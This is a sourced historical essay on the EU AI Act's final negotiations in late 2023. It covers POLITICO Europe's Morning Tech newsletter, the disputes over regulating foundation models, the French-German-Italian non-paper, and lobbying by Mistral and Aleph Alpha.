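# POLITICO Europe's Morning Tech and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, July to December 2023

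## The newsletter, the draft law and the closed talks

Morning Tech is POLITICO Europe's daily newsletter on European Union technology policy. In the second half of 2023 the Union was finishing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in closed talks between the European Parliament, the national governments and the European Commission. Outsiders followed the talks largely through leaks. The sharpest dispute was over the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. The negotiators nevertheless reached a political agreement on 8 December, which settled the main points but left the full text to be written.

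### Morning Tech and its readers

POLITICO, an American news organisation, opened its European edition in Brussels in 2015 as a joint venture with Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*. Axel Springer agreed in 2021 to buy all of POLITICO. The European website is free to read, but much of the edition's income comes from POLITICO Pro, a subscription service for organisations with a stake in EU policy. Pro subscribers got early morning newsletters, alerts through the day and longer analysis (Turvill, 2015, *Politico introduces paid-for 'professional' subscription services to Europe five months after launch*). The smallest package covered five users and one policy area. Morning Tech is part of the technology area, and POLITICO Europe (2025) advertised it on social media as one of its specialist newsletters, with a one-week free trial.

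By 2018 technology was one of twelve Pro products. Subscriptions started at €7,000 a year and could reach low six figures, according to Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe's revenues come from paid subscriptions*, and a large proportion of subscribers were lobbyists, trade association staff and government affairs professionals. Many Morning Tech subscribers were therefore probably paid to influence the laws it covered. A draft was most useful to them in the days before the next meeting, while they could still try to change it.

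It is harder to establish who wrote the newsletter in 2023. The Org's career profile *Pieter Haeck* lists Haeck as leading Morning Tech and working at POLITICO Europe since May 2021, but it is undated, so it does not confirm who wrote the newsletter that autumn. Qwoted's listing for POLITICO's 2022 AI summit named Haeck, Clothilde Goujard and Vincent Manancourt as technology reporters and Laurens Cerulus as deputy technology editor. Gian Volpicelli, who reported on the AI Act for POLITICO, joined from *Wired* in August 2022 (Roush 2022, *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe*) and left two years later (Roush 2024, *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*). He was therefore at POLITICO throughout the final negotiations, but not when the Commission proposed the act in 2021.

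The sources consulted here include no issue of Morning Tech from July to December 2023, so POLITICO's reporting appears below mostly as other publications quoted or summarised it. On 13 December 2023, five days after the political agreement, POLITICO's owner, Axel Springer, announced a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a company that the Act would regulate. The deal lets OpenAI use articles from Axel Springer's titles in answers and in training. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) lists POLITICO among those titles.

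### Models, systems and three drafts

The negotiators had to decide whether to regulate the model, the product built on it, or both. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) explained that OpenAI's GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on it. The model is a trained network that takes in text and predicts what should follow. To turn it into ChatGPT, OpenAI added a chat window, user accounts, standing instructions and filters. Other companies could pay for access to the same model and build it into their own products. A rule for systems therefore applies to the supplier of each product, while a rule for models applies once, to the model's developer.

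The terminology changed during the talks. In early 2023 most people used "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The final law uses "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, and calls a product built on one a GPAI system. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for all EU governments, was using the new terms by late November. Its note to the other governments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defined a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into a variety of downstream products. The note defined a GPAI system as one that is based on an AI model and can serve many purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else.

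Suppose a small firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of GPT-4. The three institutions entered the talks with three different positions on what obligations OpenAI would have.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to how it was used. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, described the Act as a risk-based system that puts duties on developers and deployers. The proposal banned a few practices, set heavy requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, and left most other software alone. The small firm would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight, while OpenAI would have had no duties for GPT-4 itself. This fits awkwardly with how such products are made, because the firm cannot see GPT-4's training data and would depend on OpenAI for much of the required documentation.

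National governments were discussing general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT existed. France held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that member states discussed a French text on 17 May whose definition of general-purpose systems included open-source software. France thus helped to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, although it led the resistance to binding rules for models in November 2023.

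The position the Council adopted in December 2022 postponed the hard question of how the rules would apply to general-purpose systems. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, certain high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that others might build into high-risk ones, but only after an implementing act had specified how. Implementing acts are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national experts. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have known that some duties were coming, but not yet which ones. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that so central a question should not be left to the EU's administration, given the possible consequences for companies.

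Timing explains some of the vagueness. The member states' ambassadors to the EU unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2022) and sent it unchanged to a ministers' meeting on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, had therefore agreed their position on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released and made the subject famous.

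Parliament took ChatGPT into account when it wrote its version. Two of its committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023, and Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, called the new duties for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the two earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. A new Article 28b required the developer of any foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the model, document it and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

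These duties applied before release, whether the developer offered the model on its own or inside a product. Fieldfisher, another law firm, judged from the May draft that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the text had already been in force. Fieldfisher advises companies on compliance, so its prediction is better evidence of how businesses read the draft than of what regulators would have done. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have had to meet all these duties for GPT-4 before the small firm wrote any code, and the small firm would still have had its own high-risk duties.

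The three drafts reflected a disagreement about where in the production chain the law should apply. Some wanted to regulate only finished products, while others wanted to cover the whole chain. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* illustrates the second view by comparing the foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms. The argument for regulating the model is that only its developer knows the training data and can fix a flaw once for every customer. The counterargument is that a model with no fixed purpose has no fixed level of risk, and that duties on the model burden developers whose customers may never put it to a high-risk use. By November 2023, according to Agence Europe, France and Germany were among the governments arguing that the law should follow the risk of AI systems rather than single out models.

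The Spanish presidency, which was promoting a compromise, told the other governments that the positions of Council and Parliament "seem to be motivated by the same concerns and objectives". The positions differed more than this suggests. Parliament's text would have bound model developers directly, through duties written into the law. The Council's text dealt with systems and left the content of the duties to a later procedure in which national governments would keep some influence.

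### How a trilogue works

Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text before an EU law can pass. They usually reach agreement through trilogues, closed meetings where their representatives negotiate the wording with the Commission. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) describes how the three bodies work out a final version, which Parliament and the Council then formally approve.

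The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache led Parliament's side in the AI Act talks as co-rapporteurs, alongside "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The first political session took place on the day of Parliament's vote in June and ran until nearly midnight, according to Axios' *Europe comes for Big Tech, again* (2023). Political sessions were few, and staff did much of the drafting at technical meetings in between. Before the session of 6 December, Agence Europe listed six such meetings in under three weeks.

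To agree to terms, the presidency needed a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives, and it returned to them with further requests as the negotiations progressed. One such request was the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November. Twelve topics were due to be settled at the December session, and the presidency used the note to ask governments how much flexibility they had on each of the last three, which included general-purpose AI.

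One passage shows why a negotiator would want to keep such a paper private. Council and Parliament disagreed in six places over whether the Commission should fill in details through implementing acts, which give national governments more influence, or through delegated acts, which Parliament preferred. The presidency wrote that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but asked the governments in which of the six cases they could accept delegated acts. Anyone on Parliament's side who read the answers would have known where to press for them. The Council marked the note "LIMITE", its label for documents with restricted circulation, and has since published it on its website.

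Parliament's negotiators guarded their discussions too. Table.Media's *AI-Act* (2023) reported that in October Tudorache invited the shadow rapporteurs to a dinner, without their assistants, to settle the political approach for the last rounds. Everyone else had to rely officially on later briefings. Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023) relays one in which Benifei told two parliamentary committees that the negotiators had agreed when a system on the high-risk list could be exempt from that label, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Such briefings covered what the parties had already settled, so a lobbyist or reporter who wanted to know what was still in dispute needed an insider to talk or pass on a document.

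### What each kind of evidence can show

The published law is the authority on what companies must do, but it doesn't record who proposed a clause, who opposed it or what they received in exchange. Historians have to rely on weaker sources for that.

Lobbying records can establish that a company met an official on a given day, and sometimes what the meeting was about. Influence is harder to establish, and people who claim it often have a reason to. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels campaign group, quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of the AI company Dust, who wrote on Twitter after a meeting that he had said something one week and watched "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. The post is good evidence that Polu believed he had been heard, but the announcement may already have been in preparation. Polu was pleased with his reception and the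 group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so neither is well placed to rule that out.

A leaked draft gives exact wording and usually a date, but it doesn't show that anyone had accepted the text. On 7 December, while the final talks were still under way, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) described a leaked compromise that might exempt open-source models from strict rules. The note of 28 November supports part of this account, since Spain was already asking governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk (the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models). But the note still had a placeholder for one definition, and its threshold for presuming that a model had "high-impact capabilities" was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training, ten times the figure in the eventual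 law.

A text leaked after the deal needs the same caution. In January 2024 Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the Brussels news site Euractiv, posted an 892-page text of the Act online, as Biometric Update's *Countdown for businesses to comply with leaked EU AI Act draft begins* reported. A Council official confirmed to Tech Monitor that the document was genuine but said it was an unofficial version compiled from experts' technical discussions. It was not yet law and still had to go through legal and linguistic review.

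Unnamed participants can reveal what no draft contains, such as who is isolated and who is bluffing. But they also have a side, and readers cannot tell which. Table.Media's *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023) reported that, after 22 hours of talks in December, one participant said no unresolved issues remained and another vehemently disagreed. If the reporter had reached only the first, readers would have been told that the Act was almost finished. Tudorache later gave an account under his own name on POLITICO's podcast episode *Inside the EU's tense AI negotiations*. Listeners could at least consider his interest in the outcome, because they knew he was one of Parliament's two negotiators on the Act.

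## What leaked papers and unnamed officials revealed

Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023 and, according to Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* (2023), aimed for a deal before the end of the year. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), a law firm's chronology, the negotiators dealt with the easier chapters first. By July they had agreed on the duties of companies that supply or use high-risk systems, on the bodies that would assess those systems and on technical standards, but little happened over the summer. Twelve of the chronology's fourteen footnotes link to Euractiv, two to Reuters and none to POLITICO. POLITICO's paywall may partly explain this, since a newsletter for subscribers is awkward to cite.

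### The apparent consensus of October

In early October the negotiators were still focused on high-risk systems. A proposal of 2 October would have exempted some developers in sensitive fields from the strict rules, and critics said the exemptions would make the law less certain. The focus shifted to foundation models on 17 October, when the Spanish presidency circulated a paper setting out possible compromises for the next political session. Euractiv saw the paper, as did companies with a stake in it. An industry group responded jointly with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms in European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), dated 24 October, the day of the session.

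Spain had proposed three tiers. Developers of all foundation models would have transparency duties, which according to Hogan Lovells' *Digital transformation newsletter* (2023) covered the model's architecture, pre-training and benchmark results. They would also have to respect EU copyright law and let rights holders opt out of some data collection. "Very capable" models, which regulators would identify by the computing power or data used in training, would also face regular checks by independent auditors. The third tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale". Google asked negotiators to drop this tier in its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023).

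Accounts of a consensus on 24 October rest largely on Euractiv's sources. IAPP's *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, relays a Euractiv report that negotiators had agreed how to classify high-risk systems and had developed general guidance for "enhanced" foundation models. Sidley's *EU Moving Closer to an AI Act?* (2023) has nearly the same sentence. DLA Piper wrote that the parties seemed close to agreeing on tiers, citing Euractiv. Agence Europe's own account, *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, mentions progress but no agreement. The consensus was also looser than it sounded, because the classification of high-risk systems was an open question again on 6 December, according to Eunews.

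Some signs of trouble were also public. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* quotes the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, as saying after a Franco-German cabinet meeting in October that the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe". Later that month the French, German and Italian economy ministers met in Rome. In their press release, they promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate", and the same words, including the capital C, reappeared in the joint paper of 18 November. The Rome statement therefore gave some warning of the November revolt, which several commentators described as a sudden U-turn. It was a reversal for France, which had pushed for rules on general-purpose AI in 2022.

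### The Spanish draft and the meeting of 10 November

Spain turned the October outline into legal text on 5 November, and Euractiv revealed the draft two days later. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), the draft would have required all developers of foundation models to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

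The draft set separate duties for companies that license general-purpose systems to others who put them to risky uses. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have had to name recruitment as a possible high-risk use and give the small firm the information it needed to comply. Mangin reported for Agence Europe, in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, that Spain also wanted to remove the exemptions for open-source models. Spain was reconsidering that proposal by 28 November.

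A companion proposal of 7 November dealt with enforcement. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have had exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, either on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could have demanded access to a model. The Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" models, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* also mentions a scientific panel.

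The offices of the co-rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, replied on 8 November with a text that Euractiv also reported on. They proposed to identify high-impact models by the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the computing resources and the scores on performance benchmarks. The Commission would then work out how to measure these and update the thresholds as technology changed. The Council wanted the Commission to choose the criteria as well, in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the choice of criteria too important for secondary legislation and wanted it made in the Act.

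All of this assumed that there would be tiers. On 9 November, some national officials in the Council's telecom working party, which prepares the governments' position, objected to any rules for foundation models. The next day, Parliament's negotiators met the Council's side and ended the meeting early, reportedly by two hours. Kohn and van Neerven describe the two events as a single meeting on 9 November, which cannot be right, because Parliament has no seat in a Council working party. DLA Piper and Sidley both date the breakdown to 10 November.

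Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, is a rare named witness to the meeting. He told IAPP the following Wednesday that when Parliament's team left the room on Friday, he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance", but that he was now back to 50-50. Table.Media also reported the failed meeting on 13 November. The two-hour detail has weaker support, because Kohn and van Neerven say only that it was reported.

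Reports differ on which member states objected. IAPP mentions France and Germany, Mangin refers to "several" states including those two, and Euractiv (2023) describes French opposition that had gained German and Italian support. These accounts are compatible if Italy was the quietest of the three, but none is based on a published record of the working party.

On 15 November Benifei, on Parliament's side, suggested that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the rules to a future AI body and implementing acts instead of including them in the text. He added that delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

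### The non-paper of 18 November

The three governments circulated their joint position on Saturday 18 November. Reuters reported on it the same day, in an article still available as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), and Euractiv followed on the 19th. Readers can consult the document itself instead of these summaries, because Table.Media posted a copy and Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces it.

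France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a short list of points, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted binding rules for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, and thought such rules fitted the Act's risk-based approach. For the models underlying these systems, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", drawing on principles that the G7 countries were developing in their Hiroshima process.

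The mandatory part was the model card, which each developer would publish for each foundation model to explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments gave examples of its contents from industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming (simulated attacks to find security weaknesses).

An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could set up a sanctions system if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches, but an impact assessment would have to come first.

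The governments also opposed a two-tier approach in the non-paper, but gave no reason. According to The Decoder, the reason was that rules binding only the major providers, which were mostly American, might reduce trust in smaller European ones. That would explain why governments worried about European companies rejected a system designed to burden the largest American ones most, but it is not part of their written case.

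### "A declaration of war"

Two outlets give conflicting attributions for the best-known reaction to the non-paper. On 19 November, Euractiv quoted "a parliament official", speaking on condition of anonymity, as saying "This is a declaration of war." GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, published the following week, attributes the same sentence to a member of the European Parliament speaking to POLITICO. It adds that POLITICO suggested this "power grab" could end progress on the Act.

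The difference matters a little because a member has a vote, while an official may be an assistant or an adviser. One person might have used the phrase with two reporters, or POLITICO might have quoted it from Euractiv, with GZERO Media then leaving out the credit. GZERO Media is not careful with such details elsewhere in the piece, where it calls the Council of the EU the "Council of Europe", which is a separate human rights organisation.

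The POLITICO report has not been found. GZERO Media's summary is evidence that POLITICO published a story on the dispute, but it does not show whether "power grab" was POLITICO's own description or a quotation. Only Euractiv's version can be confirmed, and it cites an unnamed parliament official speaking on or before 19 November.

### Whether to regulate uses or models

The three governments' main claim was that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model developer Mistral, had already made this argument in a comparison that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. Mensch said that people can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate C. He argued that a language model likewise has no particular use in itself, and differs from C mainly in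 being more abstract.

The comparison is fairly convincing for deliberate misuse by somebody downstream. It is weaker for faults already in the model, because a trained model brings behaviour learned from its data, whereas a programming language has little effect on what a finished program decides. If GPT-4 had picked up a bias against some job applicants, the small firm's recruitment tool could inherit it without the firm doing anything wrong. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) makes this objection more generally, arguing that without thorough assessment of the model, its biases and security gaps can spread into many applications.

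Some harms also occur before any application exists. TIME cites the example of privacy violations during the collection of training data, from a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Rules on how AI is used would not cover these violations. The governments could answer that the EU's data protection law already covers them, and they described the Act in their non-paper as a complement to that law.

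In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) rejected the idea that rules for models abandon the risk-based approach. She argued that the law needs a further risk category because some risks of very capable models are not tied to one use. She also pointed out that under the Council's 2022 text, a model developer could have avoided its duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

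The governments' second complaint was about "un-tested norms", and they had a stronger case than their critics usually acknowledged. Google had argued in October that the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a new field. Kutterer, who favoured rules for models, found much the same problem in the compromise that the negotiators eventually reached. She saw no common method for defining systemic risk and expected any threshold based on training compute to become less useful over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones. Proposals for that threshold during the talks ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a factor of 100,000, because the negotiators had no settled measure of danger.

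Self-regulation was not necessarily the better test. Companies had been publishing ethical principles for AI for years, and Verfassungsblog describes this as a way of escaping legal regulation. The same article raises the question of how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. The non-paper's public reporting of violations and threat of later sanctions partly answer this. But only breaches of the transparency requirements could trigger sanctions, so the observation period would mostly have tested whether developers published adequate cards. It would have revealed little about whether audits or safety duties work.

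The remaining premise was economic. The German representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating these models "too much too early" would inhibit innovation, particularly at the companies leading their development. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, feared rules that only very large companies could manage. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had both pressed this point on their governments. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the reasoning was that American companies were already well ahead in computing resources, funding, data and talent, and that regulation would slow the Europeans just as they were catching up.

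This is a reasonable objection to Parliament's June text, which covered every foundation model. It applies less well to the tiers, whose heavier duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them non-European. Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted to avoid accountability. That accusation is about the companies' motives and doesn't establish what the rules would have cost.

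A more specific reply is that Europe has far more companies that use models than build them. Verfassungsblog argues that the non-paper would have moved the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to thousands of small businesses and public agencies. In the recruitment example, the small firm would still have had to meet the high-risk rules, with a model card as its main source of information about GPT-4. Whether the firm would have been better off depends on how informative the card was. The governments' economic argument depends on the costs to both groups, but the non-paper does not estimate either.

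### The Commission's compromise and the deadlock

The Commission circulated a possible compromise on Sunday 19 November, one day after the non-paper. Euractiv reported on it, and TIME saw the text. The Commission replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept two tiers. All developers would maintain technical documentation in the form of model cards, an idea the three governments shared. Codes of practice would apply to models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by training compute.

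Accounts of the upper tier differ. TIME reported that the only addition for the most powerful models was a non-binding code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven also mentioned extra monitoring obligations, but found no reference to sanctions. Under either account, the upper tier was much weaker than in the Spanish draft.

It is also unclear who first thought of the tiers. A European Parliament official told TIME that the Commission had proposed them to calm governments that found Parliament's text too broad. Agence Europe attributed the approach to the Spanish presidency, while Kohn and van Neerven attribute it to Parliament. The Spanish papers are the earliest that outsiders saw, which may be why Spain usually gets the credit.

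On 21 November members of Parliament discussed the text with senior officials from the Commission and the Council. They reached no formal agreement, but two officials who were present told TIME that they expected the text to be the basis for further talks. The governments' telecom experts planned to meet again two days later, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*.

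Parliament then hardened its position. In a working document of 24 November, reported by Euractiv and cited by DLA Piper, its negotiators accepted codes of practice only as a supplement to transparency duties for all foundation models. They also wanted small businesses, civil society and academics to draft the codes.

The two sides met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament asked for binding rules only for models with systemic risk, covering cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact. Under its proposal, a future AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the models. Parliament was also willing to exempt models used in basic research and to let the criteria change with the technology. The Spanish presidency replied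 that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Its own draft three weeks earlier had gone much further, which suggests that the three governments had greatly narrowed what Spain could offer.

Their weight in the Council helps to explain this. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the three could form a blocking minority. EU voting rules require at least four states to block a law, so they needed one more government, but they had far more than the necessary share of the population. Parliament could also veto the law, and Voss wrote on X that it could not accept the non-paper. Outside experts warned the German government in a letter of 28 November, which Verfassungsblog quotes, that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

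The three governments were not completely united. Table.Media reported that when the member states' ambassadors met on 1 December, France still opposed tough rules and wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible. The Spanish presidency said it was confident of bringing all three back under the Council's common mandate. When the negotiators began their final session on 6 December, they still had not agreed on how to regulate foundation models.

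## What is known of the lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

In November, France and Germany took a position very close to what two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been asking them for. Both companies had unusually good access to ministers.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Mistral dates its founding to 28 April 2023. It raised €105 million within weeks and still had only eighteen employees that autumn, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Its best-connected associate was Cédric O, who had advised President Emmanuel Macron on the digital economy and then served as France's digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022.

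Descriptions of O's position at Mistral vary. Meyer called him a cofounder who led the company's lobbying. PRAIRIE, a French AI research institute, lists him as a "non-executive co-founder", while a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried in January 2025 puts him among the early advisers and major shareholders. The best evidence is the record of a French parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). The chair introduced O as a cofounder who held shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. O then said under oath that he had cofounded the company.

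Arthur Mensch had testified the day before and named only two cofounders besides himself, both engineers (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). The accounts are consistent if O helped set up Mistral and owned part of it but never managed it. Reports that call him chief executive are wrong, because Mensch held that post. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported an estimate that O's shares had earned him €23 million, but did not say whether he had sold any.

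O's shares and lobbying raised separate questions under French ethics rules. The HATVP, which polices conflicts of interest among French officials, conditionally approved his consultancy in June 2022. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) barred him from lobbying the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. He also could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or certain former ministerial staff, for three years after they stopped working together.

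The condition on shares was narrower. O could not invest in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped make decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. Mistral did not exist when he was in office, so the condition did not cover it. For other digital companies, the authority only suggested that he consult it before taking a client or a stake. Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the ruling by writing that O was forbidden to own shares in tech companies. The ruling did require him to ask the authority again before taking up any new professional activity within three years, and it is debatable whether advising Mistral through an approved consultancy counted as a new activity.

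The lobbying ban covered the economy ministry, whose minister represented France at the Rome meeting in October, but did not mention the president or the EU institutions. O could therefore lobby in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) says that Mistral opened an office there in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations. It also says that Macron listened to him, but cites no record of him approaching the economy ministry that year.

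On 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the French Senate that O had influenced France's position and had not declared Mistral to the HATVP (Sénat (2023)). Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, denied that private interests had dictated the position and said that the government had listened to all sides. O knew the procedure, because on 10 October, in the middle of the campaign, he asked the HATVP about joining the board of Artefact, a data consultancy (HATVP (2023)). According to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), the authority later confirmed that it had opened a file on him, though this does not establish that he broke the rules.

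O argued much of his case in public. With the chairman of Airbus and a German venture investor, he initiated an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for developers of foundation models. He also wrote that the planned rules in effect prohibited European language models. In November, Euractiv paraphrased him as arguing that the Act could kill Mistral. The drafts he was attacking were stricter than the eventual law.

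On 26 November O argued on X with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Meyer reported the next day that Tegmark had told O that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". Tegmark was also campaigning, and his institute titled that month's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act*.

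O's critics also accuse him of changing sides. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. He was still in office on 17 May 2022, when member states discussed the French text on general-purpose AI. At the 2026 hearing he said that his views had not changed at all, and that he objected to rules for the technology itself, which he said negotiators had introduced in September 2023. The distinction is real, since the 2022 text dealt with systems. But his date is wrong, because Parliament's committees had adopted duties for foundation models in May 2023, weeks after Mistral's founding.

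### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha had less need of a former minister, since its backers included SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies. In the autumn of 2023 it announced about $500 million in new funding. It also had American ties. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had sold an earlier company to Apple and worked there, and Hewlett Packard was both a supplier and an investor.

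Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It met Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, among others. In August the government invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position.

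The company did not initiate all of the contact. In an internal memo of April 2023, officials at the economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. This gave the ministry its own reason to be seen with the country's best-known AI start-up.

In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, apparently at the Rome meeting of economy ministers. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory describes the meeting as the culmination of a lobbying offensive but does not name the companies that attended. The meeting is good evidence that the three governments consulted industry while coordinating their position, but weaker evidence of what Mistral or Aleph Alpha obtained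 there.

### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to measure lobbying in Brussels. For the European Parliament, it used records that Parltrack, a parliamentary data project, had gathered on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or related field mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language. It used public information to sort the lobbyists into groups such as industry and civil society.

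| Meetings on AI in 2023 | Total | With industry and trade associations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament, to 12 October | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials, as first published | 97 | 84 | 87% |

Industry's share of the meetings with members of Parliament had been 56% in 2019–2022. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings in 2023, while OpenAI had seven. In 2024 the group lowered its figure for industry's share of the Commission's 2023 meetings to 78%, without explaining the change. The later figure may cover the whole year.

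The counts are useful evidence of who got meetings in Brussels, but they provide little evidence about the November revolt. Of the 277 meetings in Parliament, 225 took place before its vote in June, and the data end a month before France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper. The data also exclude meetings in Paris and Berlin, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their best contacts.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the researchers that OpenAI had asked her for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's staff had pushed for voluntary commitments. Her meetings count towards the industry total whether or not she agreed with the companies.

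Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and has called for Big Tech's access to lawmakers to be limited, as tobacco companies' access is. It explains how it produced its figures for Parliament, so its campaigning is no reason to reject its numbers, but its conclusions go further than the numbers support. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* presents the same findings. It is not independent confirmation, because Bram Vranken, who wrote it, is a researcher and campaigner at the group and uses its data.

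### Whether lobbying changed the governments' positions

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". The best evidence is that France reversed its position on general-purpose AI while Mistral was lobbying hard. But Parliament had meanwhile written a much stricter text than anything France had proposed, so a government could have supported the French text of 2022 and opposed Parliament's without hearing from Mistral.

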